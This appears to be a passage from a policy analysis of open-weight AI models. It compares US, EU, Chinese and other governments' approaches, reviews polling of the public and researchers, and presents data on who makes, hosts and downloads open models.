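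A Republican's job also helps predict their position. Security officials and the chairmen of the China and Homeland Security committees want to reduce the use of Chinese models, while advisers concerned with innovation resist restrictions. This is only a rough guide, because economic officials at the Treasury discussed the disclosure plan. Business interests may also matter, particularly for the Californians who opposed SB 1047, but it is rarely possible to tell from letters and bills whether a company persuaded a politician or the politician already agreed with it.

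The record also overrepresents people who chose to act. The table names 14 members of Congress, which has 535 seats, and the others may hold different views or none. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so they could issue orders and advance bills while Democrats mostly wrote letters. More Republican actions are therefore not evidence that Republicans care more about open weights.

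Recorded votes would be better evidence, but few concern open weights alone. A vote on Obernolte's combined package would also be a vote on state laws, research funding and education. Evans's bill is narrower, but a member could support it because they favour open models, because they are hostile to China, or both. Even a unanimous vote for it would not show how many members would let an American company publish a model they thought was dangerous.

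## How Europe, China and other governments treat open weights

Left and right mostly do not divide over open weights elsewhere as they do in the United States, which suggests that ideology does not drive the American disagreement. The European Union exempts some developers of open models from paperwork but regulates the strongest open models like closed ones. China's one-party government promotes open release, though in October 2026 it proposed export licences for the weights of its best models. Governments of smaller countries worry mainly about relying on foreign suppliers.

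### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

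The EU AI Act exempts some open models from three duties. Models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities at or near the frontier, get no exemption and have further duties.

| Duty of the developer | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
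| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain security | Not required | Required |

The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a model fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

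To qualify for the exemption, a developer must meet three conditions:

1. The licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.
2. The developer does not charge for any of this, though it may sell optional support.
3. It publishes the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and information on how to use the model.

Many well-known open-weight models fail the first condition. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign such an agreement, so Moonshot probably cannot claim the exemption. The Commission does allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses. This makes its test looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows none.

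A model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number as

6 × (number of weights in use at a time) × (number of text fragments in training).

A model that uses 100 billion weights and trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 calculations, just over the threshold.

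The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing.

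Some of the extra duties are hard to fulfil once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot track incidents on machines it does not control. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers allows for this difficulty and focuses instead on safeguards before release and warnings to companies that build on the model.

The law also does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 calculations, that is nearly 7 × 10^24. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, far below that level. The threshold spares people who do ordinary fine-tuning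 from heavy paperwork, but it leaves the original developer responsible for nearly all the precautions.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this system in place. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the rules for general-purpose models among the parts that continue. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described the same exemption with the same limits.

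One amendment could affect open image models. From 2 December 2026, any AI system put on the EU market must have reasonable measures to stop it from making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It is unclear whether a filter that users can easily delete would count as reasonable.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. Some of the companies are Chinese. The questions about copyright and data concern duties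 that apply even to open models that are exempt from other rules. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European and American systems differ most over the strongest open models. The Trump administration's voluntary review framework covers only closed models, while the EU's safety duties apply to any model that poses systemic risk, open or closed.

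### Who wanted the European exemption

Open-source organisations, including GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons, asked European lawmakers in July 2023 to make the EU's AI Act easier on open development. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The European Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, insisted on binding rules. The final Act has binding rules, which are lighter for many open models but not for the most advanced ones.

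Party affiliation is a poor predictor of these positions. A centrist president led France, a social democrat led Germany and a right-wing prime minister led Italy. Benifei opposed the German government even though he belonged to the same European Parliament group as the chancellor's party, and Tudorache opposed the French government even though he belonged to the same group as the president's party.

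National industry explains more, since France and Germany each had a developer of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But the three governments objected to strict rules on all general-purpose models, so their proposal is only indirect evidence of their views on open weights.

### Why China's government promotes open weights

China is the hardest case to explain for anyone who links open weights to liberal politics. The US House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council, or cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee considers this a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with products that are hard to stop using. It also reports that state investment funds and subsidised computing help developers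 bear heavy losses.

The committee's chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, and a description by a few researchers does not prove what the government intends. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to publish weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that they were following the American leaders, and that openness won them trust, users and recognition but reduced their revenue. The companies' interests have mostly matched the state's, so it is hard to tell how much the policy changed their behaviour.

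The Chinese government also gives up little control at home by promoting open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, and mostly deal with content. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow those rules even if it downloaded someone else's model. The government can therefore let weights spread while it controls hosting and public use. The same weights give customers abroad an alternative to American companies.

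### Beijing's proposed export controls

The Chinese government has become more cautious as its companies have caught up. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The July report links the talks partly to concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

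On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban the export of six, including certain tools for writing malicious code, and require licences for the other seventeen. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, unpublished source code or important checkpoints if the model meets any one of three criteria:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
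- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had met the first criterion by 20 October. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but only a fifth of the Chinese threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. Developers could avoid the size criterion by building slightly smaller models, but the ranking criterion might still apply to those models. Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

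The proposal is more lenient towards open releases than these criteria suggest. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that the controls would not cover technology already published, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter registered them. Because Global Times is state media, it is a good source for the official position but not for how officials will apply the rules.

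Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and paid connections, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing would thus control the transfer of weights more tightly than access to a service. American officials who worry about data reaching China should prefer looser control of weights and tighter control of services.

Since 16 October, China has required companies to register before they license listed technologies, including model weights, for use abroad, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The paper warns that exporters cannot yet rely on the promised automatic licences. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with state television. The export controls themselves were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills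 Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Even if officials approve every open release, registration adds paperwork and gives the government advance notice of which models are about to leave the country. The government could also later replace automatic licensing with case-by-case decisions, though it could not control copies that people had already downloaded.

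Some developers are already releasing less. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models. The proposed controls may have contributed. But before the ministries published their proposal, Alibaba had also kept an earlier flagship closed at first, so it may simply want to sell access to its best model.

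### The argument from national independence

Many countries have no leading AI developer and little hope of creating one. Open weights appeal to them because a foreign company or government cannot switch off a copy that runs on their own machines. The Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, makes this argument in an editorial, warning that relying on one supplier would let a single government disable a country's AI "overnight". The American export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 showed that this danger is real.

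The editorial is a newspaper's opinion, not Indian government policy. But Indian companies use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that they now face uncertainty about future releases. Singapore's government has gone further by building its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

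The centre, a Brussels think tank, objects that switching from American closed models to Chinese open ones replaces one dependency with another. This is partly right, but the two dependencies differ in what a foreign government could cut off.

| What a country relies on | The model it uses now | The next version | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign open-weight model on its own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
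| A domestic model, open or closed | No | No | Yes, unless it makes its own |

A downloaded model therefore gives a country temporary independence. How long it lasts depends on how quickly the model falls behind and whether the country has enough chips to run it. The last row also shows that a country with a good domestic model gains independence whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The independence argument for open weights is therefore strongest for countries that cannot build a good model themselves.

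The centre estimates that the EU hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 75% in the United States. It wants the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, but not to require open models where closed ones are much better. Virkkunen also wants Europe to build its own models so that it does not depend on American or Chinese ones. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has suggested that Europe should not try to lead in developing the most advanced AI, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

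Customers may not wait for a European alternative. In October 2026, Mistral presented its Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model from outside China. The same week, news emerged that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

Stanciuc also reports that two EU bodies have begun testing Chinese models. The Commission's research centre runs them on its own secure computers and did not ask the developers for special access or licences. Being able to test models this way is a practical benefit of open weights, even for a government that distrusts the supplier. The Commission says it does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

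### Britain and the Paris declaration

Britain has concentrated on testing models. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Britain had no rules specific to open weights, though its AI Security Institute was evaluating advanced models and ministers had promised an AI bill.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI for the public. Britain and the United States did not sign, but the declaration covered many other subjects, so this does not show that their governments opposed open models. Britain's Labour government said the declaration did not deal adequately with global governance and national security. The Trump administration endorsed open weights in its AI Action Plan five months after the summit.

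### How much of the American pattern appears elsewhere

| Government | Who governs | Policy on publishing weights | Attitude to foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans | Encourages it; no mandatory review | Some restrictions on Chinese models |
| European Union | A coalition of centre-right, socialist and liberal parties | Fewer duties for some open models, full duties at the frontier | Wants European alternatives; tests Chinese models |
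| China | The Communist Party | Promotes it, but proposes export licences for top models | Wants foreign users to adopt Chinese models |
| Britain | Labour | No specific rules as of July 2025 | Tests advanced models |
| Singapore | The People's Action Party | No policy on release established here | Builds on a Chinese open model |

The slight tendency for Republicans to favour release and Democrats to oppose it does not appear elsewhere. In Europe, governments of the left, centre and right took the same side, and politicians from the same political family disagreed with each other. China promotes open weights without any commitment to limited government. A belief in free markets or individual liberty can lead someone to support release, but governments also support it for other reasons.

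Concern about where models come from extends well beyond America. American committees fear dependence on China, European officials fear dependence on both China and America, and Beijing wants some control over what it gives to foreigners. Governments everywhere also struggle to balance economic growth against security. In Washington, advisers disagreed publicly over this balance, while China's commerce ministry has tried to serve both aims with a proposal to control the best models and make licences easy to get for open ones.

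The fear that closed laboratories will use safety rules to eliminate open competitors is strongest in the United States, which has the most powerful closed laboratories. Mistral's objections in Europe were different because it was a smaller company trying to catch up, and it sold closed models as well as publishing open ones.

A country's position in the AI race seems to predict its policy on open weights better than its government's ideology does. A country whose companies are behind has little to lose from publishing weights and may take customers from the leaders. This fits China, which promoted release while its companies were catching up and proposed controls once they came close. America fits less neatly. It leads in closed models but still encourages open ones, partly because it trails China in open models.

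Five governments are too few to establish that a country's position in the AI race matters most in how it treats open weights, and they also influence one another. China's threshold of 10^26 calculations, for example, is the same as the one in Biden's 2023 executive order. The final Chinese rules will be a better test. If position in the race does matter most, Beijing would be expected to refuse more licences as its models approach the lead, even though the same party remains in power.

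## What surveys show about the public and AI researchers

Few pollsters have asked whether companies should publish the weights of their AI models, and the answers depend heavily on wording. In one poll, American voters opposed "open sourcing" powerful models by two to one. In another, three-quarters of adults thought decentralised AI would do more for innovation than centralised AI. Democrats' and Republicans' views on AI in general have diverged since 2024, but that is weak evidence that they disagree about open weights.

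### Polls about openness itself

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, asked the most direct question. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for it on 2–6 September 2023. According to *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The other 30% took neither side. The institute left the word "weights" out of the question because it expected few people to know it, so respondents may have been thinking of something vaguer, such as giving everybody access to powerful AI.

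A Harris Poll survey for DCG, a company that invests in cryptocurrency and decentralised networks, got the opposite result. The online survey, conducted on 21–25 April 2025, showed 2,036 adults short descriptions of decentralised and centralised AI. Of the respondents, 77% thought decentralised AI would benefit society more, and 75% thought it would do more for innovation. Among voters, 56% preferred decentralised AI, including majorities of both parties.

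DCG uses "decentralised AI" to mean systems that use blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, to spread control and reward contributors. It owns tokens in one such network, so it profits if the idea becomes popular. People can run an open-weight model without a blockchain, so respondents who liked DCG's description did not necessarily want companies to publish weights. Some of the survey's statements were also hard to reject. For example, DCG's *Decentralized AI, User Empowerment, and Enhanced Privacy* quotes the statement that more people would have access to AI's power if a few big companies didn't control it.

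Each sponsor got the answer that suited it, but respondents may have been sincere in both polls, because most Americans seem to fear both the concentration of AI in a few companies and its misuse. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) found deep concern among 1,006 adults about a handful of companies dominating AI. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans said large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos saw a high risk of AI hacking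 secure computer systems. A poll question that raises only one of these fears will probably find a majority on that side.

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled nearly 1,000 people on a conservative argument for openness. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, had defended open-source AI as a protection for free speech and a remedy for political bias. The poll, described in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), asked people to choose between more secure models that would guard against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. They preferred the more secure models by 43 points. The wording put openness at a disadvantage, since few people want a less secure model. But only 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance about open source and bias, although they had a partisan reason to side with him.

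### Testing, off switches and exports as substitutes

Pollsters ask far more often about government review of AI models before release. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of several such questions, which the institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026.

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government testing, focused on national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
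| Support a formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Prefer required review to voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Prefer a formal review, like that for new drugs, to relying mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 76% | 64% |

Republicans are 9 points more favourable in the first row, and Democrats are 12 points more favourable in the last. Nearly all of the change comes from Democrats, since Republican support stays between 62% and 66%. The first question describes testing that the federal government, under Trump, was already doing, and includes a warning that the government could gain too much influence over companies. In the last question, the only alternative to government review is trusting the companies. Democrats may have been reacting to who would hold the power, though the questions differ in too many ways to be sure. The survey included about 350 Democrats and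 340 Republicans. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error for a party gap is nine or ten points, so only the 12-point gap is clearly more than chance.

News reports can leave out the alternative that respondents had to reject. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, for example, presents the 68% as simple support for a formal review. The AI Policy Institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is more careful and shows support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, which may attract people with unusual views.

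Voters, like companies, can support review and hold either position on publishing weights. A question in the same survey about an "off switch" is more relevant to publication. 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing those systems' weights, because nobody can switch off every copy. But the institute did not specify how the switch would work, and probably few respondents were thinking about downloadable weights.

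Export questions raise the same difficulty, and on these Republicans are more restrictive than Democrats. The institute found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. In its June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to such countries, according to TIME. These answers probably reflect views about China rather than about open weights. Publishing weights makes them available to China along with everyone else, so if the answers were about openness, they would put Republican voters at odds with the Republican politicians who promote American open models. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) included a threat to open-source AI among several objections to export controls in a single question, so the answers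 could not isolate people's views on openness.

Most people probably have no settled opinion about releasing model weights. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults on 22–28 June which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure. People unsure of something so basic are likely to base their view of open weights on what the pollster tells them. A better survey would explain plainly what publishing weights means, randomise which argument people read first, and ask separately about American and Chinese models and about frontier and weaker ones.

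### Party differences on AI in general

Democrats are usually more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The gap was wide when AP-NORC asked about the pace of development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done enough (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It was small in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), and almost absent when Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked about risk to society (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Napolitan News Service (2026) found slightly more concern about weak regulation among Republicans, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

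| Source | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | September 2026, adults | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| The Pulse of NH | October 2026, adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
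| Eom and colleagues | October 2025, 2,519 adults | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 42% | 48% |

The partisan gap is much wider when a question names politicians. In an earlier Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. In the same survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That 65-point gap was still the smallest for any policy area tested, and the share of respondents who said the two would have done about the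 same, 24%, was the largest. Voters don't yet seem to think the parties offer clear alternatives on AI, and probably few have noticed the parties' positions on weights.

People's views of AI may be tied more closely to their expectations about jobs than to their party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that views did not closely follow partisanship. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

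The parties do differ on whether America should work with other countries on AI regulation, which matters for release because rules on publishing weights would have to bind foreign developers to be effective. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The gap was much smaller when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards for advanced AI, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans favoured.

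### Whether attitudes follow the party in power

Some of the party gap is new. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) has asked 11 new people every day since 18 April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and 8,551 people had answered by 31 May 2026. From December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before, so Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much federal power their party holds.

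The Pew Research Center found a sharper reversal. The table shows the share of adults with little or no confidence in each institution, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The 2026 survey ran from 17 to 23 February, and each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
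|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that party loyalty alone caused the change. Democrats tend to want more regulation and Trump has resisted it, so they have a reason besides party loyalty to doubt that his government will regulate well. The timing in Jones's data counts somewhat against that explanation, because Republican support overtook Democratic support before Trump took office. But his respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and are not fully representative. With only eleven respondents a day, or about 330 a month, the monthly averages for each party are also imprecise.

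Party control explains only part of what people think about AI. On Jones's scale from −3 to +3, average support for AI development among all respondents fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Most Republicans in the Annenberg surveys also said the government had done too little to regulate AI, even though their party was in power.

There has been only one change of president in this period, so a temporary reaction to Trump's victory looks the same as a lasting realignment. If the reaction is temporary, the gap should close or reverse when a Democrat next wins the White House. Any party gap on open weights that a pollster found now might also reverse.

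### Trust in companies is not support for openness

Republicans have also come to trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, after the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

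A company's relations with Trump seem to explain these gaps better than its policy on releasing weights. The party gap has grown both for Nvidia, which campaigns for open weights, and for OpenAI, which sells mainly closed access. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign the July letter, has almost no gap.

Distrust of companies can also lead to either position. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI may want free models that weaken its hold on the market, or may want to stop every AI company from releasing models without independent testing. The same is true of distrust in governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Someone who distrusts both the US and Chinese governments might want a model that neither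 can switch off, or might not want models from either country.

### What researchers think

The best survey of researchers is old, dating from September and October 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Most supported sharing research openly, but while 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority (59%) supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm.

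The 22% wanted an absolute rule. Many of the other 78% may have supported publishing weights in most cases but thought researchers should sometimes withhold a model. They answered in the year of GPT-2, when the models they might have withheld were far less capable than today's. Still, the result suggests that support for open science did not commit most researchers to publishing every model, even before the dispute became commercial and political.

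Later surveys of researchers on this question are scarce. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll on the website YouCongress in which AI experts split over whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The wording assumes that such a model would give real help with these weapons, which is the most disputed premise of the case against release. An expert could still oppose the ban as unenforceable, or because a textbook can also be used that way. The poll is informal, so it is weak evidence of the whole profession's views, and it does not show whether researchers who vote differently also disagree about releasing weights.

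## Who makes, hosts and uses open-weight models

Open weights have spread control over the use of AI more than control over its production. Many companies host open-weight models, and customers can easily switch hosts. But a few developers, most of them Chinese, make the models people choose, and the strongest models need hardware that few users own.

### How weights reach users, and how researchers count them

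Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face. ModelScope, a Chinese site, offers a similar service, and people also share weights over peer-to-peer networks, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Nobody has a full count of these copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that without one, it is hard to study the models' risks or weigh their drawbacks and benefits.

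Other users send requests to a commercial host, often through OpenRouter, which passes each request on to a suitable model. Some developers now restrict hosting. In 2025, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). By contrast, K3 has a $20 million revenue threshold for hosts, which the newsletter Interconnected calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Developers also wait longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and their reasons have shifted from safety checks towards commercial concerns, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a summary of RedMonk's analysis.

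| Evidence | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for a model's files | Includes automated and repeated requests; leaves out other sites and all use after the download |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | Modified versions that people publish | Leaves out versions that companies keep private |
| OpenRouter tokens | Fragments of text processed through one marketplace | Leaves out private machines and customers who buy directly from a developer |
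| Developer surveys | What respondents say they use | Rarely shows how much they use it |

Because of these weaknesses, download counts can greatly misrepresent how much a model is used. A software team's test program that fetches a small model every hour adds 8,760 downloads in a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one.

### Who makes the models people download

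*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and have since moved well ahead.

| Developer's home | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% |
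| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% |

China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. Without Qwen, the Chinese total falls to about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Qwen and Llama alone contribute

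46.3² + 23.4² ≈ 2,690.

The 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A large share of downloads gives Alibaba less power than the same share of a closed market would, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or charge more for them. But it still decides what to change in the next version and whether to publish it.

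Downloads mainly reflect the popularity of small models, since about three-quarters are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the tracked models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. After adjusting for size and age, Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had reached 17 to 20 times their download target for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below its target. Total downloads therefore understate how well American developers do among large models.

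Automated traffic is less likely to explain the number of derivatives, because someone has to modify a model and publish the result. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Thousands of people are therefore adapting models independently, but most start from the same company's work.

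### What people run through hosts

The shift to China was even faster in OpenRouter's data, where Chinese developers' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, but the data cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so Meta may still have had some use. By then, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led. The speed of the change suggests that developers of open models have little lasting hold on their users.

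Chinese models have also gained on closed American ones. In May 2026, OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and Chinese laboratories about equally, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In June, use of the American models grew by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which implies that the Chinese models had about 64% of the two groups' combined use. The figures for August are less clear. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes all 60% to Chinese models.

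Open models look more important when measured by tokens than by requests or revenue. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the five models that processed the most tokens in June were all open, but that open models did not lead in the number of requests. A single long coding job can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates that they account for about a third of use but 4% of revenue. If Mozilla's estimate measures use in tokens, closed models earn about twelve times as much per token.

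OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, because people who choose a marketplace probably care more than most about price. The House committees investigating Chinese models warn that its data could "drastically understate" use of those models, because companies can run them privately. But the data also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. Both omissions are substantial, so OpenRouter's shares should not be read as shares of all AI use.

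In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by the research company SlashData and Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones (51% against 63%). The rates were nearly equal at small businesses, but at large enterprises they were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. SlashData infers that a lack of money or expertise is not the main obstacle, because large enterprises have more of both.

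### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House committees' investigation focused on three American companies, all of which said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It told House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open ones. Its chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

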